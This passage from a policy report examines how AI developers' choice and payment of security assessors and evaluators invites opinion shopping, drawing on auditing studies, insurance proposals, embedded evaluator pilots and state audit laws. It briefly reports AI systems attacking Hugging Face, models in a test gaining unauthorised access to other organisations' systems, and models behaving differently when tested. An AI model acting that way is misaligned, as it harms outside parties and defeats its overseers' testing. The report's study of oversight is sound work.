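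Proper audits cost about $400 more per factory each year than the old ones, and the repeat checks added $180. Using pollution charges from China and Colombia, the researchers valued the cleaner air and water at $7,275 per factory. They called these figures tentative and could not rule out that the reform had no net benefit.

Pollution is also unusually easy to check. An engineering college can measure the same pollutant at the same pipe a few days later with the same equipment. Two competent teams examining the security of model weights might find different weaknesses, so a disagreement between them would not show that either had been lenient.

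The researchers mention a theoretical alternative, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought this would be impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to encourage factories to pollute. It may suit security better, because a regulator could have a harmless weakness planted in a developer's defences and see whether the assessor reports it. However, someone at the developer would have to know about it and could warn the assessor.

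### What Gujarat did next

Gujarat changed its rules in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors to factories at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match, and factories pay a fixed cost for the audit. In J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, Duflo welcomed the adoption of "key components" of the tested system. J-PAL's account of the reform includes no figures on the accuracy of audits since then.

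### South Korea's assigned auditors

South Korea began assigning auditors to some companies in 1991. *The Effect Of Auditor Designation On Audit Opinion* (Ryu, 2015) describes this as an exception to companies choosing their own auditors. A government commission picked the auditor for companies that seemed likely to manipulate their accounts.

After a broader reform, assignment became routine for listed companies. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, explain that since 2019 a company has chosen its own auditor for six years, after which the regulator appoints one for the next three. The company still pays the appointed auditor, but it can't switch to a more agreeable one during those three years, so it can't credibly threaten to dismiss it. The rule also limits a company's ability to shop for opinions by keeping a lenient auditor.

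Evidence on the older, selective system is mixed. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, looked at accruals, audit hours, modified opinions and other measures, and did not find that assigned auditors did better work. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) concluded that assignment might improve quality. The regulator had assigned auditors to suspicious companies, whose accounts were probably already worse, so a simple comparison with other companies would tend to make assigned auditors look bad.

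The periodic system should allow a fairer test because a company's turn depends on the calendar rather than on suspicion. Kim and Kim found that the system was associated with better financial reporting. Their main measure was earnings smoothing, in which managers shift profit between years to make the company look steadier than it is.

A less favourable study, which South Korea's financial regulator commissioned from the Korean Accounting Association, found no clear improvement in audit quality from the reform as a whole, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. The association did see some benefit from periodic assignment. It said that companies with assigned auditors had paid higher fees for more hours of work, and that quality had improved on two measures, accruals and the corrections auditors made to draft accounts, according to the same newspaper's *Accounting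 Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

Companies replied that accruals had already improved in the year before the assigned auditor arrived. They argued that the prospect of a new auditor was therefore enough, whether or not the regulator chose the replacement. The timing fits the idea that auditors become more careful when a competitor will soon examine the same accounts. But an auditor may worry more about a successor chosen by the regulator than one chosen by the client, so the timing doesn't show that ordinary rotation would have had the same effect.

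Cost is the companies' main complaint. The average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to a survey reported in Asia Business Daily's *Excessive Corporate Burden*. The reform also introduced standard audit hours and audits of internal controls, so assignment can't explain the whole increase. Assignment may explain some of it, because a company that has to accept a particular auditor is in a weak position to negotiate the fee. The experiment in Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee in advance.

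In March 2023 the regulator was considering whether to relax the rule, either by lengthening the period of free choice from six years to nine or by shortening the assigned period from three years to two (*Asia Business Daily's Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery*). Either change would reduce the share of time that companies spend with an assigned auditor from 33 per cent to 25.

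South Korea may have gained less than Gujarat because its audits were better to start with. Auditors of listed companies there already faced regulators, investors and possible lawsuits, whereas many auditors in Gujarat were apparently not even taking measurements.

### Appointment by a regulator, at the company's cost

A regulator can also order assessments case by case, when it has a reason to. In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets financial regulators order a "skilled-person review" of a bank or another firm they supervise. The regulator decides what the reviewer examines and receives the report. It can appoint the reviewer itself or make the firm hire one that the regulator approves, and the firm pays either way.

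Direct appointment protects better against opinion shopping than letting a firm propose its own reviewer, because the firm can sound out several candidates before proposing one. Even a directly appointed reviewer may hope to win other work from the firm or its competitors. But the arrangement shows that a report can reach someone who can act on it without being made public.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) describes some proposals for AI that would go further and give the work to a single independent body or a government assessor. Developers could not then switch assessors, but any blind spot would affect all of them, and they would all have reason to lobby the same body. The Center also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

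### A pooled fund

A central fund separates the client's payment from the assessor's income. The researchers in Gujarat proposed that the regulator charge every factory that needed an audit and use the money to pay the auditors and the people who recheck their work. The regulator already charged factories for its own sampling, so the main change would be to treat failure to pay the audit fee as an offence.

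Compulsory payment matters because clients can also put pressure on a voluntary fund. If five AI developers each supply a fifth of the fund's budget, one that leaves after a bad report cuts the budget by 20 per cent, and the fund's managers may then prefer milder assessors. Someone other than the client must also appoint the assessor. If developers could use the fund to pay an assessor of their choice, a lenient assessor would still win more work.

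### Making an insurer bear the loss

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) argues for compulsory liability insurance. The essay, published first by AI Frontiers and then by the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, objects to the conflict of interest in proposals that let developers choose and pay the private bodies that certify them. If developers had to carry insurance instead, insurers would stake their own capital on their assessments of the risk.

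An insurer would examine the developer's security itself or hire an assessor. Suppose a theft of model weights would lead to a claim of $1 billion, and the yearly chance of theft is 2 per cent at a well-protected developer and 6 per cent at a poorly protected one. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, the fair yearly premiums are $20 million and $60 million. An insurer that mistakes the poorly protected developer for the well-protected one undercharges it by $40 million a year, so the insurer has good reason to pay for a strict assessor. An assessor that the developer hires might earn $1 million and, unless someone sues it, lose nothing if it is wrong.

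Insurers may also see benefits that individual clients ignore. In a January 2026 post for the Institute (also known as LawAI), an author who works for an AI insurance company pointed out that a fireproof house also protects its neighbours, but its owner has little reason to pay for their safety, while an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every fire prevented. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

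### Where insurance may fail

An insurer has a financial interest in preventing losses only up to the most it can be made to pay. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion and a theft could cause damage of either $1 billion or $50 billion. The insurer pays $1 billion in both cases, so it has no financial reason to demand a safeguard that would reduce the damage from $50 billion to $1 billion. Raising the policy limit helps only up to the amount the insurer has the capital to pay.

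Several proposals would raise more capital. Trout (2024) suggests a compulsory government scheme that would cover AI disasters and charge developers according to their risk, but concedes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurred. Someone would still have to estimate how likely the disaster was, and the investors might rely on the same letter as everyone else.

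Developers could also insure one another. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that making developers share liability for catastrophes would give each a direct stake in its rivals' safety, and notes that many of the largest US law firms already have mutual insurance. Each member would then want strict assessors for the others but a lenient one for itself, and the members together would control the insurer.

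Estimating the risk is difficult because insurers have little experience of it. In another post for LawAI, a critic compares AI insurance with cyber insurance, where companies often kept attacks secret and insurers did not know how frequent or costly they were. Most early policies covered only data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Insurers' records then became less useful as attackers changed their methods. Thefts of model weights would be rarer than these attacks and might also go unnoticed. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that US insurers have been excluding damage caused by AI from corporate policies.

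A developer that can choose its insurer can shop for a lenient one. In the earlier example, an insurer that charged the poorly protected developer only $20 million would lose money on average. But it would have a 54 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, and by then its managers might have collected their bonuses and left. Insurers are less likely than directly hired assessors to compete on leniency, because they pay for some of their mistakes. This deterrent is weakest for rare disasters, because those mistakes take longest to appear.

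### The case for letting clients choose

Companies have good reasons to want a say in who examines them. The audits in Gujarat were standardised, so one certified firm could replace another fairly easily. Security assessments vary more, and the developer may know better than a regulator which assessors understand its systems. AI Frontiers reports that supporters of private certification argue similarly that private bodies are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition keeps their standards current.

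Suppose there are five assessors. Two are experts in a developer's kind of system and would find 80 per cent of its serious flaws, while the other three would find 40 per cent. If assessors are assigned at random, they will find 56 per cent on average. If developers choose their own, those that want to learn about their flaws will pick an expert, and those that are opinion shopping will avoid the experts. Assessors will therefore find a larger share on average under free choice if more than 40 per cent of developers choose for competence. However, the developers that avoid the experts probably have the most flaws. If the regulator could tell who the experts were, it could assign one of the two at random to each developer, and they would find 80 per cent of every developer's serious flaws.

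Letting the developer choose its assessor can also be faster. A developer can rehire an assessor that already knows its systems, whereas a regulator has to find one that is available and free of conflicts. That search may delay the release of a model or the repair of a weakness.

Trust between developer and assessor is harder to replace. A developer that fears a leak may give an assigned assessor only the access the rules require, and even an independent assessor will then miss things. Technical measures can reduce how much each side has to trust the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind in which the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

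A regulator could let developers reject an assigned assessor, but this would bring back some opinion shopping. In the earlier example of three honest assessors, a deficient company that can reject one without giving a reason will reject a strict one. This raises its chance of a wrong pass from 20 per cent under random assignment to about 28 per cent, still well below the 50 per cent it would have if it chose its own assessor. Requiring evidence of a conflict of interest or a security risk would make the right to reject harder to abuse.

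## Do AI developers that choose their own security assessors face the same pressures?

AI developers and their assessors face most of the same pressures as companies and their auditors, but fees are probably not the strongest of them. The leading developers have invited in at least two nonprofit assessors, one of which takes no payment. But all assessors need access, and a developer that controls access can weaken an assessment without replacing the assessor. There is more detailed public evidence about model evaluators, who study how AI models behave, than about security assessors, who examine whether someone could steal the weights.

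### Who examines the developers in late 2026

The main recent evidence on security comes from assessments that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the work without access to its internal systems. If so, Anthropic could not have used a contract to narrow the assessment, but it could dismiss the result as uninformed. An assessor that a developer hires sees more, but it works on the developer's terms.

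In an August risk report, Anthropic itself conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated some threats as out of scope, including sophisticated insiders and government hackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws. It added that no other leading developer met that standard either.

Both companies have also described their arrangements with model evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

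A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors that would work inside the company for a limited time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as the alignment of its models (whether they behave as their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring systems, but doesn't list the protection of the weights.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week engagement by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The listed terms don't specify who may end the work early, but OpenAI hardly needs that power over such a short engagement, since it can decline another.

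Apollo Research's pilot is longer (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI may remove confidential information from the final report.

| Arrangement | Size and length | Announced access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes, with no veto for Anthropic |
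| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Models, training records and monitoring information | Apollo publishes, but OpenAI may remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Transluce publishes, but OpenAI may request redactions |

### Payment and dependence on a few clients

Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The experiment in Gujarat suggests that Anthropic is right about the funding. But by DeAngelo's reasoning, one fee may put little pressure on a firm with as many clients as Accenture. The pressure could be greater if a developer also bought consulting from its assessor, because the assessor could then lose far more than the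 assessment fee.

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Transluce can't keep any of this support as profit, so the support gives it little reason to be lenient. A nonprofit like Transluce may still have commercial interests. It offers software for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and AI developers are obvious potential users.

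Dependence on a handful of clients looks more serious. Few companies build the most advanced models, and METR is already working with two of them. In DeAngelo's simplest case, an assessor with four equally valuable clients would cover up for one of them unless the chance of discovery exceeded 25 per cent. For weight security, the chance may not be that high.

That calculation assumes that the assessor's income comes from its clients. A nonprofit assessor may lose donors who pay for independent scrutiny if they learn that it has been covering up problems. This gives nonprofit assessors an advantage over company auditors, provided that the donors haven't invested in the developers.

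### The hope of future access

Future access works much like a quasi-rent for an assessor that takes no fee. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so they should end in mid-January. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that has broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing up its findings while negotiating for the access it wants next.

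Losing access could hurt an evaluator more than losing a client hurts an auditor. An auditor can use the same skills on another company in the same industry, but an evaluator that OpenAI shuts out can't study OpenAI's unreleased models anywhere else.

Some evaluators have nevertheless published uncomfortable findings. In November, three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. The report caused concern in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research has criticised OpenAI in public while negotiating with it. These cases show that evaluators can resist the pressure, but not how often they give in, because an evaluator that softened its report would be unlikely to say so.

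### Staff, shares and deadlines

The people qualified to assess a developer are often people it would like to hire. An evaluator who hopes for a job there may write a gentler report, and one who used to work there may trust former colleagues too readily. OpenAI's protocols for its programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period delays when a lenient evaluator could be hired, but it doesn't make a former employee less trusting of old colleagues.

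OpenAI has the right to approve Transluce's staff and may screen them for problems of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a client that can reject individuals could also keep out the most demanding ones and benefit, as some Chinese companies did from a change of audit partner.

Suppose an evaluator who once worked for a developer still owns $2 million of its stock. A report that cuts the share price by 5 per cent would cost that person $100,000. Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate, and such a ban is easy to state and fairly easy to check. It should also cover shares in rival developers, which give an evaluator a reason to be too harsh.

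Release deadlines put more pressure on some assessments than on others. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). An evaluator who wanted another week was in effect asking the developer to delay the launch. Teams that work inside the company for months have more time, and a security assessor could follow a yearly schedule that doesn't depend on any model's release.

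A listed company must file audited accounts, so its auditor can delay the filing by refusing to sign. A developer whose assessment is voluntary can usually launch without the assessor's letter. The developer therefore has one less reason to pressure the assessor, but the assessor also has little power to insist on more time or more evidence.

### Control over redaction

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report before publication and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

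The same committee can hear disputes over access and redaction after they have gone through OpenAI's point of contact and its executives. Transluce may also approach the committee directly if that route fails. An audit committee plays a similar role in disputes over accounts. This arrangement should make an unreasonable redaction riskier for OpenAI's managers, provided the committee understands the subject well enough to recognise one.

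*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which also call for time to fix findings before publication. This is reasonable for a security flaw. However, an assessor that writes its letter after the repairs could truthfully describe good protections without mentioning that a thief could have got in a month earlier.

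Redaction is a greater problem for security assessments than for studies of model behaviour. A report on whether a model deceives its users can often keep most of its evidence after the developer removes the confidential parts, but in a report on weight security those parts may be nearly all the evidence. Transluce's right to disclose that restrictions affected its conclusions would be useful here, because that disclosure would not help anyone steal the weights.

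### Why a narrower scope may matter more than a new assessor

Suppose a developer's security has ten parts, three of which contain one serious flaw each. An assessor finds each flaw in the parts it examines with probability 0.8 and never raises a false alarm. If it examines all ten parts, it misses all three flaws, and so issues a clean letter, only 0.8 per cent of the time. A developer that can quietly try up to three such assessors, whose errors are independent, raises its chance of a clean letter to about 2.4 per cent. A developer that uses a single assessor but limits it to one randomly chosen part has a 76 per cent chance. If the developer picks a part it knows is sound, it is certain to get a clean letter.

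In the last two cases the developer does not need a lenient assessor and benefits more from a strict one with a good reputation, because readers will trust its letter. There is also no departing assessor with a grievance and no successor to ask awkward questions.

OpenAI's choice of assessors fits this concern better than it fits a search for leniency. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the four assessors good picks and was glad that OpenAI had invited them without being forced to (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But he concluded that the programme fell short of the commitment that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

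A developer can narrow an assessment by limiting its subject or the models, documents or people available to assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any OpenAI employee not approved in advance by the company. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet existed for this kind of work.

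Employees who have permission to talk to an assessor may still not answer candidly. In October, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of letting AI companies police themselves. Employees who think criticism could get them fired may also keep quiet with an outside assessor, especially if the company knows who spoke to whom.

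A developer's choice of what to test can matter as much as its choice of assessor. Apollo Research argued in September that testing only a finished model is not enough, because a model may cause harm inside the company before its release, many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring rather than on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research gave the example of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. The cause arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

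The same argument applies to weight security. An assessor that examines only the servers running a released model may never see a research team's copy of the next model. The resulting letter could be accurate about the servers, but readers could learn very little from it about the risk of theft.

The scope can also depend on which claims the developer decides to make. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. An assessor that checks only the developer's claims may never examine a weakness that those claims don't cover. SOC 2 reports have a similar limit, because the client writes the description that the accountant examines.

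Developers have honest reasons to limit access. Each additional person who can reach the weights gives a thief another possible way to get them, and outside testing can go wrong. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar describes three incidents involving Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. A misunderstanding between the two companies left a test environment connected to the internet, although they had told the models that it wasn't. In each incident, a model then gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

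A narrow scope is easier to disclose than an abandoned engagement, because it takes only a sentence in the letter. Readers may still take the letter to cover more than it does, as Edelman thought visitors did with TRUSTe's privacy seal. Broad access also has limits. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that outsiders' access to AI companies produces useful results. A small team given six weeks with a large collection of test records, for example, may have time to examine only a sample.

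### OpenAI and Apollo Research

Apollo Research and OpenAI began to disagree publicly about scope within three weeks of the programme's launch. Apollo wanted to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned and under control. Its plan asked four questions:

- whether training gives models an incentive to subvert those methods;
- whether evaluations can bring out such behaviour;
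- whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally;
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of changes to training, and monitoring systems. It also promised access to researchers who could explain the material.

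In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, head of research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking.

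The two statements are partly compatible. Chen referred to initial access, so OpenAI may have planned to start with one part of one model's training and add more later. The words "selected" and "relevant" also let OpenAI decide how much material to provide. But OpenAI's promise covered more than one model, and it included monitoring systems as well as training records. A reader of that announcement would not have expected the whole assessment to cover only one part of one model's training. If OpenAI intended the narrow access as a first step, it could settle much of the argument by publishing the later steps and their dates.

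If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't answer most of its own questions. Seeing one part of one model's training might help with the first, but it wouldn't show whether subversion occurs during internal use and would give only limited evidence about whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims within the assessment's scope. Von Arx made the earlier criticism to NPR, so the two comments come from one group and shouldn't count as independent judgments.

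The public evidence doesn't show why OpenAI limited the access. It may have wanted to avoid an unfavourable finding, which would make this a form of opinion shopping, or it may have wanted to protect secrets and its researchers' time. An outsider would see the same restriction either way. Apollo also had an incentive to go public, since criticism might help it get better terms.

Outsiders know about the dispute partly because OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo had already used that freedom to say the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes. It accepted the pilot anyway. An evaluator in that position has to weigh a poor assessment against none, and a developer that knows this can offer worse terms.

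A security assessor bound by an ordinary confidentiality agreement could not have made the same complaint. If the developer had limited the assessor to one data centre, the assessor could have refused to sign, and readers would have heard nothing. It could also have signed a letter about that data centre, which might have reassured readers.

### Aswad's questions about Anthropic

Anthropic's more generous terms have also drawn doubts. On 22 October, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, on the law and policy site Just Security, whether the company's approach to independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic had published its update a week earlier, so it was not replying to Aswad, but parts of the update are relevant to the question.

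METR's broad access and its freedom to publish without a veto address two of the largest pressures, scope and redaction. Anthropic's position on equity addresses a third. The pressure from selection remains, because Anthropic chose METR and Accenture and is deciding which other evaluators to invite. An outsider can judge METR by its published work but can't tell whether Anthropic passed over a stricter candidate.

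Oversight also requires someone who can act on a bad finding, as Gujarat's regulator could by closing a factory. METR can embarrass Anthropic and inform lawmakers by publishing a bad finding, and that may be enough to change some decisions. But the threat of publication is weaker than the threat of closure, and it is weaker still for security findings that METR could not responsibly publish in detail.

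Like Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic argues that evaluators should examine the material it can't make public and then share their evidence and conclusions. This works fairly well for studies of model behaviour. A security assessor could share much less of the evidence, so readers would have more reason to ask how the developer chose the assessor.

### How the pressures differ from those on company auditors

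In some respects, AI assessors are in a weaker position than company auditors, because they have no settled standard to point to when a developer objects to a finding. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes widespread questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. By Magee and Tseng's reasoning, such disagreement makes a developer's threat to replace its assessor more believable.

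RAND's levels give security assessors a common scale, but applying it still takes judgment. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This should help readers compare how much freedom evaluators had, but AEF-1 doesn't specify what result should count as a pass.

Unlike auditors, AI assessors don't have a long record of lawsuits from which to learn what a careless opinion can cost. Investors who sue an auditor over false accounts can usually show what they paid for their shares and what they lost. If model weights were stolen, the people harmed might have no ties to the developer or the assessor, and they would have to show that the stolen model caused the harm.

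The shortage of qualified assessors has mixed effects. A developer with few alternatives can't easily find a more lenient assessor, and Newton and colleagues found more shopping for control opinions where auditors competed closely. Replacing a well-known assessor may also attract attention. But assessors have few potential clients too, so both sides have a lot to lose from a quarrel.

Other differences favour the AI assessors. Nonprofits with outside funding can afford to lose a developer's fee, while an audit firm depends on fees. Journalists also follow the leading developers closely. The dispute over Apollo's access was in the news within days, whereas a dispute between a medium-sized company and its auditor may attract little interest. Press coverage can substitute for some formal disclosure, but only when someone is free to talk about the dispute.

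Most developers also don't yet need a clean security letter to do business. Anthropic admitted in August that its security wasn't good enough for its most capable models and kept selling them. By contrast, a company that received a going-concern opinion might have trouble borrowing money. AI developers therefore gain less from opinion shopping at present, but they would gain more if customers, insurers or governments began to require a letter. Anthropic has signed a White House accord whose members pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

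### Would outsiders know if a developer had replaced an assessor?

The dispute between OpenAI and Apollo Research is about scope, and the two were still talking on 5 December, so OpenAI has not replaced an assessor to get a better result. A confidentiality agreement could easily keep such a replacement secret. Several of the current arrangements are also only weeks old, so developers have had little time to replace an assessor.

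Suppose developers replaced two assessors for this reason in a year, and each replacement had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public. Outsiders would have an 81 per cent chance of hearing of neither, so hearing nothing should raise the odds that there were no replacements, rather than two, by a factor of only about 1.2. If each replacement had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing of neither would fall to 4 per cent, and hearing nothing would raise those odds by a factor of 25.

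Terms like those of Apollo and Transluce let evaluators describe their working conditions, so these evaluators may also be able to explain why their work ended. A security assessor under a strict confidentiality agreement is less likely to be able to do so.

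## Do current rules on AI audits guard against opinion shopping, and what could a public letter disclose?

Current rules on AI audits do little to prevent opinion shopping. Illinois and California restrict financial ties between developers and auditors, but neither requires a developer to explain why it replaced an auditor. The European Union's Digital Services Act limits how long an online platform may keep the same auditor, but it doesn't require an explanation either. A public letter could reveal a change of assessor without describing any weakness in the developer's security.

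### How the rules compare

The table covers the Illinois audit law, two California laws and Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Developer | Left to the parties | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Platform |
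| Who pays | Developer | Left to the parties | Developer may pay market rates | Platform |
| Conflict rules | No financial interest in each other; no pay tied to results | No interest likely to impair independence; no auditing one's own work; limits on job moves | No pay tied to results; no dependence on the client's management | No related consulting for a year before or after; no pay tied to results |
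| Duty to explain a change | None | None | None | None |
| Limit on tenure | None | None | None | Ten consecutive years |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Register of auditors | Standards for IVOs | Audit report without confidential details |

The tenure limit in Article 37 is the only rule in the table that deals with changes of auditor. The first platforms came under the Act's strictest duties in August 2023, so the limit can't force a change before 2033. Until then, platforms will change auditors only by choice or because the auditor has left.

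Each published report names the auditor and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, so outsiders can at least see whether the auditor or the opinion changed from one year to the next. But if a platform dismisses an auditor before the report is finished, readers see only the successor's name and opinion.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

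Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count.

These rules prohibit bribes but don't limit the quasi-rent, which is the future earnings above costs that an auditor loses if the developer replaces it. Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 a year above its costs from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. The developer may not offer the auditor $1.5 million for a clean report, but it can hire another auditor next year, and the first auditor would then lose the same $1.5 million.

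The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the Act's main section, which requires it to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models. It need not cover the weights of released models, although these may be just as valuable to a thief. Because the developer writes the framework, it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so readers can see whether it has lowered its standards.

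The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must list the people who did the audit, explain their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest, so readers get much more than a short letter. Since the lead auditor has to sign each report, readers should also be able to see whether a developer used one auditor in 2028 and another in 2029.

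A mid-audit change of auditor would be harder to detect. The duty to publish begins when the developer receives the report. If the developer reads a critical draft, dismisses the auditor and hires another, it may have to publish only the second auditor's report. The Act doesn't require that report to mention the first auditor. The developer can also impose confidentiality requirements on its auditors to protect business information, and it might argue that these cover why the first audit ended.

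Another provision, which bars a large developer from making materially misleading statements about whether it has followed its framework, might catch the worst cases. If a developer announced that an independent auditor had found full compliance but hid an earlier auditor's draft that found the opposite, the state's attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading. The developer could reply that it honestly and reasonably believed the second auditor, which would exempt the statement under the Act.

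Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest developer covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A critical audit report could cost a developer more. The law firm Cooley warns that the findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers secret. A developer therefore has a reason to stop an unfavourable audit before the auditor finishes writing up the findings.

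Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience. The firm advises developers to start evaluating candidates now. This is sensible advice, but a dishonest developer could use these evaluations to find out which candidates would be lenient, and the Act doesn't require developers to name the candidates they rejected.

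### California's two laws

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers reported that it had failed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's laws, and the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, announced the signing in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

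The version that passed is much weaker than the one AI Frontiers described. In an early draft, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, which would have made a lenient certifier very valuable. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but doesn't have to accept its conclusion. A favourable audit can still help in a lawsuit, so a developer has some reason to shop for one.

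SB 813 requires a state agency to set the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 2028. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge them market rates, and the agency will develop procedures for suspending IVOs that have conflicts of interest or fail to follow appropriate standards.

Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report that covers any change in its funding that affects its independence. An IVO that lost a client worth a third of its income might have to disclose the loss. This is the closest California comes to requiring disclosure of a switch, but the report could come a year after the switch, and the client would not have to explain it.

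The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, which examines the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Whether a voluntary assessment of weight security is covered may therefore depend on which controls it examines.

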